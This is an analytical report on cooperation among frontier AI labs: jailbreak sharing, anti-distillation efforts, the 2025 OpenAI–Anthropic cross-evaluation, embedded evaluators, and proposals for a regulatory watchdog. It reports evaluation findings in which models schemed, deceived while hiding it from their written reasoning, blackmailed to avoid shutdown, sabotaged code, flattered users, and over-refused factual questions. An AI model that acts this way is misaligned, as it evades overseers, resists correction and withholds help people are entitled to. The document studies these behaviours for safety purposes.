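In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* said that members had since shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and computer security requests that could have legitimate or harmful purposes. The update did not say how many warnings members had sent, which companies had sent them, or which models had changed as a result, so outsiders cannot tell how often members share information or how important it is.

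Members can see what they receive, but not what another company withholds. The public description mentions no requirement that a company contribute before it can benefit, so free riding is possible. This is probably a minor problem for jailbreaks, because a lab that sends a warning loses almost nothing when its rivals use it. Sharing capabilities of concern is more difficult, because a lab that warns its rivals that its unreleased model can design a cyberattack without help also reveals how advanced the model is. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such knowledge usually makes everyone less careful. The Forum said that members had shared every kind of information the agreement covers, but the concrete examples in the February update were all flaws, jailbreaks and safety procedures.

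The Forum wants to extend the arrangement, beginning with a trial that would include frontier AI companies outside its membership. In a May 2026 issue brief, it also called for clearer legal protections to encourage sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). Meserole asked Congress for guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law, and on when the government might have to publish what they tell it in confidence. He also advised lawmakers to strengthen existing channels, one of which he runs, instead of creating new ones.

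### Sharing against distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. It can give the student much of the teacher's ability at a fraction of the cost of developing the teacher. Labs routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and sometimes let customers distil the labs' models for products that won't compete with the labs' own. They object to what they call adversarial distillation, in which a rival breaks their terms of service to collect outputs in bulk.

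The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed it was sharing information about model copying through the Forum, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The stated aim was to detect copying attempts, but the companies have not said exactly what they exchange. Sharing information can speed up detection. A company that collects outputs through thousands of accounts can move to Google's models once Anthropic blocks it, and Google would spot it sooner if Anthropic had described how those accounts behaved.

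The labs have a strong commercial reason to cooperate against unauthorised distillation. US officials have estimated that it costs American labs billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with the findings. A cheap imitation can take customers from all three companies at once, which largely removes the usual difficulty of cooperating with a competitor.

The security argument is also reasonable. As Meserole explained to Congress, distillation can transfer a model's abilities without the safeguards its developer added. A foreign government could then use the copy to attack the United States. If the copy's developer releases it openly, criminals anywhere can run it on their own computers, where the original lab can't refuse their requests or close their accounts.

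Critics see self-interest in both arguments. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's complaints about Chinese labs in February drew mockery because American companies defend their own mass collection of other people's writing as fair use. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both warned policymakers about powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) noted that companies with closed models stand to gain from greater scrutiny of open ones.

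Copied models may be dangerous even if the labs warning about them profit from stopping the copying. But the labs would have had good reason to share this information even if copied models were harmless, so the episode is weak evidence that they would share information for safety's sake alone.

The exchange has not ended the practice. In November, AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reported that Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found evidence of increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' outputs. Copying might have spread faster without the labs' cooperation, but no public figures show how many attempts it has stopped. Legal doubts may also have limited the cooperation. Meserole told Congress that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

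### Joint cyber defence

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its Claude Mythos Preview model to find and repair flaws in important software. Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of whether an AI agent can find and exploit security flaws by itself. Anthropic initially decided against a general release because attackers could also use the model to find and exploit flaws.

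Google was one of the launch partners, along with Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and several security companies. Anthropic also invited dozens of other organisations that maintain critical software and offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model. A flaw in a web browser or operating system can expose people who have never used an AI product, so fixing it helps many people outside the companies involved.

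By taking part, Google could use a competitor's model that ordinary customers could not buy. Google did not depend on Anthropic for this kind of work, since its own Big Sleep agent had found about 20 previously unknown flaws in widely used open-source software by the summer of 2025. Anthropic let its partners use the model but did not explain how it had built it. Google was also a large shareholder in Anthropic and stood to gain from Anthropic's success.

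OpenAI was not a launch partner in Glasswing. In February 2026 it had started its own programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, which also gives approved security specialists access to advanced AI abilities. Meserole mentioned both programmes as examples of what the industry was doing for defenders. However, the two companies run their programmes separately, and Glasswing is better described as cooperation between Anthropic and its partners than as a joint project of the three main labs.

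### Research written together

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other AI systems can read these steps for signs that a model is planning something harmful. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, July 2025) argued that this opportunity to monitor models was valuable but fragile. Its authors, about 40 in all, included Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, as well as researchers from Meta, Amazon, the UK AI Security Institute and independent research groups.

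They asked developers to preserve monitorability, the extent to which an overseer can learn what a model is doing by reading its reasoning. They recommended that developers study what increases or reduces it, measure it in each new model, publish the results, and consider it when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. They were concerned that new training methods or designs might produce better answers while making the written reasoning less informative, or do without written reasoning altogether.

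Researchers at two of the labs soon took up the request to measure chain-of-thought monitorability. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* in October 2025, and Guan and colleagues at OpenAI followed in December with a broader set of tests in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Preserving monitorability is a bigger commitment than measuring it, because a company might have to turn down a cheaper or more capable design whose reasoning overseers could no longer follow. Neither paper commits Google DeepMind or OpenAI to do that. The position paper didn't commit any company either, since its authors signed as researchers and could not bind their employers.

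Joint research can have a large effect without a formal agreement. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Legg, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted a way to teach machines goals that are hard to write down. In their experiments, people compared pairs of short video clips of a system's behaviour, and the system learned to do more of what they preferred. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all later used versions of this method to train their chatbots, partly because it made the products better as well as easier to control.

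Some other safety methods have spread in the same way. Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its own that December, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024. The frameworks differ in detail, but all three link stronger safeguards to more dangerous abilities. Governments were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic's example was only one influence on its rivals.

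OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, in 2024, partly to track whether models were becoming able to act autonomously, which it treated as a possible danger. Its rivals adopted the test, and Meserole told Congress that the leading Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models of early 2026 all scored around 80%. By then companies were quoting their scores to attract customers, which shows that a shared safety test can also become a way for labs to compete.

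### What sharing has cost

People often call information sharing the easiest form of cooperation, and the evidence so far suggests that it requires little of the labs. Dues of around $500,000 a year are negligible for these companies. A lab that reports a jailbreak spends some staff time and perhaps suffers slight embarrassment, but it gains some protection from the public anger that would follow an accident at another company. Sharing information to counter distillation probably increases the participating labs' profits.

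Anthropic gave up more for Glasswing, offering $100 million in credits for computing power and delaying the sale of its best model to most customers. The credits cost Anthropic less than $100 million to provide if its prices include a profit, and the project introduced its model to some of the largest technology buyers in the world. Most of the sacrifice was the delayed release, which Anthropic chose without asking Google or anyone else to hold back a model in return.

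Sharing was easy in these examples partly because the labs chose what to share. Most of the information concerned a common enemy, such as a hacker or a company copying their models, or a flaw that everyone wanted to fix. Sharing would be much harder if a lab had to tell its rivals that its unreleased model had become dangerous while it was still deciding whether to continue training. The March 2025 agreement allows a company to send such a warning, but the Forum has never published an example of one.

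## Testing each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in the summer of 2025 and published their results in August. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind. Such testing gives a lab less control over what its rivals learn than sharing a warning through the Frontier Model Forum does, because a rival runs the tests and publishes the results.

### How the exercise worked

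OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, and the Claude models can run with reasoning on or off.

OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, which lets outside software send a model questions and receive its answers. This kind of access doesn't let testers inspect a model's inner workings or training data. Both companies relaxed some of the external safeguards on their models because these would have interrupted the tests. The models kept whatever caution they had learned in training, which the testers wanted to examine.

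Each company chose its own tests and ran them on the other's models with very few changes. OpenAI tested whether models followed instructions, resisted manipulation, got facts right, and schemed, meaning that they deceived people or secretly worked against their wishes. Anthropic tested for flattery, deception, power-seeking, self-preservation and willingness to help with harmful requests. It also tested for less conventional behaviors, including whistleblowing and what it called "bizarre behavior".

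### What OpenAI found in Claude

A business that builds a product on a model gives the model standing instructions, which it should follow even when a user asks it not to. In one of OpenAI's tests, the instructions contained a password and users tried to extract it. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. When users pressed the models to break other standing instructions, the Claude models did slightly better than o3 and beat OpenAI's other models by more.

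Claude's weakness was answering factual questions. OpenAI turned off web browsing and asked for details about real people and for short facts on many subjects. The Claude models refused as much as 70% of the time. On the questions about people, these refusals kept their rate of false answers very low, but o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers, along with more false ones.

The trade-off is clearer on music questions. For every 100 of them, Sonnet 4 refused 81, answered about 5 correctly and got about 14 wrong, while Opus 4 refused 62, answered about 19 correctly and got about 19 wrong. These figures have little bearing on everyday use, since such questions are almost trivial for models that can browse the web.

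OpenAI tested the models' resistance to manipulation by trying about 20 variations of each of 60 forbidden requests. The reasoning models from both companies resisted most attempts, though each failed at least a few times, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed more often. Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini. After reading the answers themselves, OpenAI's researchers attributed most of that gap to mistakes by the automatic grader. The grader recognised blunt refusals but often missed subtler ones, which were more common in Claude's answers.

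To test for scheming, OpenAI ran 13 simulated tasks 100 times each. It had designed them with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. In one task, a model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. o3 and Sonnet 4 schemed least, and Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on than off. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models.

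The models differed in how openly they schemed. When o3 planned to lie, it usually wrote this plainly in its reasoning. Opus 4 often avoided any language that suggested deception while still deceiving, which makes its scheming harder for an overseer to catch by reading its chain of thought.

### What Anthropic found in OpenAI's models

According to an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, the tests took place in June and July 2025 and found no egregious misalignment in any model. OpenAI's o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most measures. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved worse than comparable Claude models, particularly by being more willing to help with harmful requests. Engadget reported that Anthropic found some flattery in every model except o3.

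VentureBeat listed o4-mini among the models that resist manipulation. That is compatible with the summary, because a model can be hard to trick and still too willing to help someone who asks directly.

### What the results can show

A lab's own tests reflect the risks its staff have thought of, and a rival's staff may worry about different ones. Zeff (2025) reported in *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* that the exercise aimed to find such blind spots. OpenAI said that Anthropic's more unusual tests were useful for this reason. On most other subjects, Anthropic's findings matched problems that OpenAI was already working on. Confirmation from a competitor is still useful, because a competitor has no reason to overlook these problems.

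The results are not a sound basis for ranking the two labs. OpenAI's staff had written many of the conversations about conflicting instructions by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, then replayed them to Claude. Claude may have different weaknesses that these conversations didn't test, so its good score may be partly due to the design. OpenAI had also developed almost all the scheming tasks against its own smaller reasoning models. The opposite bias is also possible, because a lab that uses a test for years may train its models to do well on it. Nobody has measured how large either effect was.

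Differences between the products also make the models harder to compare. OpenAI's models accept an extra layer of instructions from software developers, and using it raised GPT-4.1's score above 0.75 in a test where the model had to act as a tutor without giving away answers. Claude had no equivalent layer, so OpenAI didn't use the layer in the main comparison. GPT-4.1 may therefore follow instructions better in a real product than that comparison suggests.

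The exercise also provides little evidence about unreleased models, which may be more capable and have fewer safeguards. It measured what models tend to do in deliberately difficult situations, but did not estimate how often they would do it in ordinary use. Each company may have been more polite in its report because it knew the other was about to publish findings about its products.

### What happened afterwards

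OpenAI said that GPT-5, which it launched in early August, flattered users less, gave fewer false answers and resisted misuse better. GPT-5 came out too soon after the tests for them to have shaped it much, and OpenAI attributed its progress on misuse partly to a new training method of its own. OpenAI also published its first evaluations of flattery alongside GPT-5. Anthropic later released Petri, which its *Alignment Science Blog* describes as an open-source tool that uses AI agents to create test environments for other models. Anyone can use a tool like this to run some of these tests on a public model without arranging an exchange.

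On 1 August, after the tests but before the reports, Anthropic announced that it had cut off OpenAI's API access. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that OpenAI engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, before GPT-5's release. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its models or use them to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing the two companies' models on coding, writing and safety. OpenAI called this standard industry practice and called the decision disappointing.

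Anthropic told WIRED that it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, as The American Bazaar noted, so the dispute was about product development rather than the joint tests. But the two are hard to separate, because an engineer who tests Claude's hacking ability for safety reasons also learns how well a competitor's model programs.

Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, called for more testing between rivals when the reports came out. Anthropic welcomed the precedent but expected closely coordinated exercises to be only a small part of its safety testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI*. The 2025 pilot is still the best-documented cross-lab evaluation, and Google DeepMind did not take part.

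Labs can study each other's publicly available models without an agreement. In 2025 Anthropic reported that, in some simulated situations, models from across the industry would blackmail a user to avoid being shut down. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, added cases in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud. But without an agreement, a tester has to work with the rival's safeguards switched on, and the rival has no duty to respond.

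### Who else could do the testing

Outside scrutiny can come from rival labs, but government institutes such as CAISI and independent nonprofits such as METR also test frontier models. Both can work from outside a lab or, if the lab agrees, place evaluators inside it.

| Tester | Skill | Access | Independence | Danger of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival lab | Very high, from building similar models | In 2025, public models with some safeguards relaxed | Financially separate, but gains if the other lab looks bad | High, because it could use what it learns |
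| Government institute | High, and can draw on secret knowledge of weapons and hackers | Whatever a lab agrees to or the law requires | No product to sell, but exposed to political pressure | Moderate, since it builds no rival model but may have to disclose records |
| Independent evaluator, working outside | High in a few specialities | Public models, or more if the lab agrees | No rival product, but needs the lab's goodwill | Low, because it sees little |
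| Embedded evaluator | Depends on the organisation | Can include training records, internal tools and staff | Same as above, with closer daily contact | High, because it sees a lot |

An independent evaluator has less use for a lab's secrets than a rival does, but it still depends on labs. Although METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. A lab could withdraw both after a harsh report. METR has some protection because it can also test released models without the developer's help, as it did in 2025 with two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

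The case for embedding evaluators in a company is that problems can arise well before a model's release. Outsiders have usually examined a finished model shortly before it is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's own staff are using it, for instance by corrupting the training of its successor. The danger also depends on things that testing the model cannot measure, such as whether the company monitors every copy and how it responds to alarms.

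### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit Anthropic unilaterally to embedded evaluators and to ask governments to require the same of other frontier companies. The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The comparison is imperfect because Anthropic picks its own evaluators, whereas a bank's supervisors answer to the state.

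Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported that they would have desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving this kind of access to a METR team. The team has six members, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

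Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic and Accenture said they each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Its own criteria, in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), exclude evaluators that own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. METR fits these criteria better than Accenture, because Accenture earns money by helping businesses adopt AI and has now tied a large investment to the partnership.

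METR published its first results from this deeper access on 5 November. It had examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because faster research could leave people too little time to understand each new model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models as of mid-July had posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed a threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

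METR's willingness to disagree in public is a good sign for the arrangement, but readers can't easily judge who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could state its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence behind them. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, so competition between the labs determined how much of the evidence the public could see. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

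### OpenAI's promise and its pilot

Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would take part in a pilot:

- *Apollo Research* has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. As Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains, they will investigate whether models try to undermine the systems that keep them under control, and whether their written reasoning would give them away.
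- *METR* will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- *Transluce*, a research organisation, has six weeks on site to review how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- *Goodfire*, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

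*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of partners but said Goodfire's role looked like contract work. METR's presence at both companies is potentially more important, because METR could compare their practices from the inside, which neither company can do. That could bring it close to being the trusted outsider that an agreement between labs would need. METR also has to keep each company's secrets from the other, and OpenAI's rules for assessors cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

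The pilot gives less access than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If another employee approaches them, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, which may discourage employees from raising concerns about management.

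Apollo also can't publish what it learns from these conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it may not ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

OpenAI replied to NPR that embedded evaluation has no established standards, that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the voluntary commitments OpenAI made at the White House in September, but not Altman's pledge. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), written before Apollo's own pilot began, adds the requirement that evaluators' findings influence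 what a company decides to do next. Anthropic and OpenAI still make that decision themselves.

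## What Demis Hassabis and other leaders have called for

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a body that might eventually have the power to stop the release of any frontier model sold in the United States. It could also coordinate a slowdown among the labs. Some outside evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company lets them block a release. Hassabis had called for international oversight of AI since 2023, although he opposed that year's best-known proposal for a pause.

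### From the pause letter to Davos

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei refused to sign it. Hassabis later explained that only the signatories would have stopped, while a pause needs the whole world to take part, including China, and that nobody was able to monitor one. He also thought a long pause could make things worse, because chips and data centres would keep improving. After a ten-year moratorium, a gifted programmer at home might have as much computing power as a data centre has now. The race would then involve far more people than today's few leading developers, who at least know each other.

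At the end of May 2023, Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The leaders of the other major labs, except Meta's, also signed. Hassabis would have liked an extra sentence about the benefits of AI, but he wanted credible people to contradict the view that there was no risk. The statement called for no specific action, so signing it burdened a company much less than a pause in AI development would have.

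He made a more concrete proposal that October, shortly before the British government held a summit on AI safety. Milmo (2023), in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, reported that Hassabis wanted to start with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research for governments. As quoted on cur.at, he hoped this would lead to an international research centre for AI safety, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, and perhaps one day to an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that would audit AI systems. Such audits would require governments to admit inspectors, which a panel that only writes reports would not need.

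Governments seemed unwilling to cooperate. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign a communiqué on AI safety that critics already considered too weak. Hassabis said there that the more AI becomes a race, the harder it is to keep safe, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. He thought rules would work only if most countries agreed to them, but he had no specific plan for getting them to agree. He was no more hopeful in London that June. The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025) quoted him as saying that any meaningful effort had to be international, and AFP's *International agreement on AI ‘hard to achieve', says Google's AI chief* (2025) reported that he wanted "smart, adaptable regulation".

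Hassabis made his best-known remark about a pause in a Bloomberg interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) dates the interview to 20 January 2026. Emily Chang asked whether he would advocate a pause in developing bigger models, to give regulation and society time to adjust, if all the other big AI companies were willing to join. "I think so," he replied. In the longer quotation in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), he said he had always hoped that the best researchers would take the final steps towards AGI together, in an international version of CERN, with help from philosophers, economists and social scientists. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards.

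AI safety advocates applauded, but the writer Robert Wright, whose newsletter is the source of that longer quotation, thought it was an easy thing to say, since nobody expected all the other companies to agree any time soon. At another Davos session that week, Amodei also said he would prefer a slower pace but doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

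Most of what Hassabis said at Davos is consistent with his refusal in 2023, because a pause that everyone joined would resolve his objection that only the signatories would stop. It would not resolve his point about chips, which would keep improving unless the pause covered them too. He may have changed his mind about that, or he may have been thinking of the slower joint research he went on to describe. Such research would need a very different agreement from a halt.

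### The Stanford talk

At Stanford University in May 2026, Hassabis said that the labs were in a prisoner's dilemma (transcript in McDowell, 2026). Making a model safer takes longer than releasing it as it is, he said, so "a defector has some advantage".

Hassabis said he would ideally have built AGI in a research facility like CERN, even if that took perhaps ten years longer. In the meantime, specialised systems would have brought many of the benefits, as AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, already does. He thinks chatbots ended that possibility because they turned AI into a commercial product that companies could improve with more engineering and money.

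He wanted some form of government involvement urgently but thought ordinary regulation was too slow. Rules written two years earlier would almost certainly be the wrong ones, and leading scientists still could not agree on a short list of necessary checks. He therefore asked for light rules that could change quickly, probably with information from the leading labs, which see the newest models first. This is sensible, but it gives the labs considerable influence over rules meant to restrain them.

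Hassabis also said the lab leaders already discussed safety and security with one another and needed more forums for candid talks. The following week he said he was discussing possible safety measures with leaders at other top labs but would not give specifics, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. That was nearly four months before Lehane's disclosure in Washington.

If the labs are in a prisoner's dilemma, voluntary standards will not be enough without a penalty. But Hassabis also told the Stanford audience that everybody wants safety and nobody wants a catastrophe, which sounds more like an assurance game. The plan he published in July allows for both possibilities, since it begins with voluntary review and could later make review compulsory.

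### The July 2026 essay

On 14 July 2026 Hassabis published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wrote that AGI was probably only a few years away and that progress was outpacing anyone's understanding of the technology. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he had spent months briefing the Trump administration, other lab leaders and European officials, and he wanted the proposed watchdog to start work before the end of the year.

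The month before, the administration had frozen Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order. Anthropic then negotiated for two and a half weeks with no established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had vetted. Hassabis called the episode "a bit of a wake-up call", and The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis wants a Wall Street-style referee for AI* concluded that the timing of his essay was deliberate.

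Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a standards body like FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American brokerage firms, which a federal agency oversees. The body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from the AI industry, to hire world-class researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale testing. It would work with federal agencies and national laboratories on national security tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and Hassabis told Axios that most members should be independent.

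TechRadar thought it would be difficult to make such a watchdog independent enough to challenge the companies paying for it. An independent majority would help, provided the companies did not choose its members, but Hassabis did not say who would choose them.

A model would count as a frontier model if it reached certain scores on benchmarks that the body would choose and regularly update. Any organisation with such a model would become a "Frontier Lab". The body would encourage these labs to publish technical details of their models, keep strong internal cybersecurity, vet key staff and spend enough on safety research. Other models, such as those from startups or universities, would be exempt.

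The exemption spares small developers a review they might not be able to afford. However, it could let dangerous models through if the body raises the line as models improve. Suppose the line is 80 points this year, and a model that scores 80 can help an amateur make a biological weapon. If the body raises the line to 90 two years later, a new model that scores 80 will be exempt but just as dangerous. Hassabis told Axios that serious cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be available in open-source models within 18 months, so this could happen soon. The body could keep the line fixed for the most dangerous abilities, but then more developers would need a review each year.

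Labs would at first voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Because 30 days is the maximum, a lab could submit a model later and leave the testers less time. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", passing them could become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the US market. Labs would also work with the body to fix critical flaws found after release.

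A review at this stage comes too late for damage that a model does before its release, as in the Hugging Face breach.

The body would test models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk areas, and for deception and attempts to bypass safeguards. It would also check that labs followed good practice, such as putting digital watermarks on AI-generated images and having models write out their reasoning in readable form. If Hassabis's plan were compulsory, a lab that abandoned readable reasoning might fail the review.

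At first the body would develop its tests in consultation with the labs, so the companies would be helping to design the tests for their own products. It would update the tests perhaps every quarter and replace those that had become too easy. Eventually it would write its own tests and keep them secret from the labs. A lab that knows the questions can train its model to answer them without making it any safer.

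Hassabis mentioned only briefly that, in a serious enough situation, the body could go as far as coordinating a slowdown among the frontier labs "if deemed necessary".

### What the essay leaves open

Hassabis did not say who would decide that a slowdown was necessary. If the board decided, it might have to act against the companies that funded it. If the government decided, a president could use the power against a company that had fallen out of favour, or refuse to use it for fear of losing to China. If the labs had to agree among themselves, any one of them could block it. Semafor described the proposal as potentially a "mandated pause", but Hassabis wrote about coordinating a slowdown, which leaves unclear whether a lab could refuse. He also did not explain whether labs would have to limit training, releases or both, or how the slowdown would end.

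The essay also lists no penalties. Once review became compulsory, a lab whose model failed would be unable to sell that model in the United States. That is a serious threat to a company with a product ready to launch, but a much weaker one to a lab that secretly keeps training during a slowdown, since it has nothing on the market to withdraw. The body would need ways to detect and punish secret training, and tests before release provide neither.

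The framework would rely on the American market to bring in foreign labs. A European company with many American customers would have good reason to submit its models. A Chinese developer that earned little in the United States would lose little by refusing, and if it released its model openly, Americans could download it from a server abroad. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* noted that it was unclear why rivals such as China would heed an American body. Hassabis hoped the American effort would be a starting point for shared international standards. Starting with American rules is more modest than his position in Paris, where he said that rules had to be international because otherwise nations would compete.

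### Amodei's and Altman's plans

Amodei and Altman also published proposals that summer. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that the government should treat frontier models as it treats aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can ground unsafe planes, and he wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe models.

Anthropic had focused on laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Amodei said that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules might have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real risks. He thought Claude Mythos Preview had settled whether the risks were real.

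Under his plan, a qualified third party would have to test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model only because of these risks, and the law would have to protect companies from political favouritism. Labs would also have to guard their models against theft and report safety incidents promptly.

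Amodei's plan uses a computing-power threshold to define frontier models, while Hassabis's uses benchmarks. A lab knows roughly how much computing power it will use before it starts training, so under Amodei's plan it can tell early whether it will face a test. But distillation can give a model dangerous abilities with comparatively little computing power, and such a model might fall below the threshold. Hassabis's benchmarks would be more likely to identify it, though only after someone had built and tested it.

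At the AI Impact Summit earlier in 2026, Altman said the world might need something like the IAEA for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). On 17 June, he raised the idea of a forum for global standards at a G7 summit lunch with heads of government, which Hassabis also attended, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Altman then set out the idea in the Financial Times on 1 July.

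SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that Altman wanted the United States to lead the forum, which would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others. It would set standards, assess risks impartially and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. It-daily's *Global rules for artificial intelligence* reported that Altman used both the IAEA and global aviation standards as models.

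Access is a real incentive for a country without a frontier lab, but China has several strong developers and needs it less. The arrangement would also suit OpenAI, because countries would be rewarded for good behaviour with the right to use products like the ones it sells.

| | Hassabis | Amodei | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | FINRA | FAA | IAEA and aviation standards |
| Who would run it | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | The government, with tests by an agency or approved private organisations | A US-led international forum |
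| How labs come under the rules | Voluntarily at first, later as a condition of selling in the US | By law from the start | In return for access to AI |
| Main sanction | Exclusion from the US market | A government block on release | Loss of access to frontier models and markets |
| Other countries | Could adopt the American standards | Join a coalition of democracies that shares chips and withholds them from adversaries | Join the forum and follow its rules |

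*AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) found that the three men agreed on independent testing before release and on American leadership, but not on how much power the government should have. Hassabis and Amodei are closer than the comparison with FINRA and the FAA suggests. Amodei would let private organisations do the testing if the government authorised and inspected them, and Hassabis would put his private body under federal supervision. They differ more over the first year or two. In that period, a lab could ignore Hassabis's body and release a dangerous model, whereas under Amodei's plan the government could block the release.

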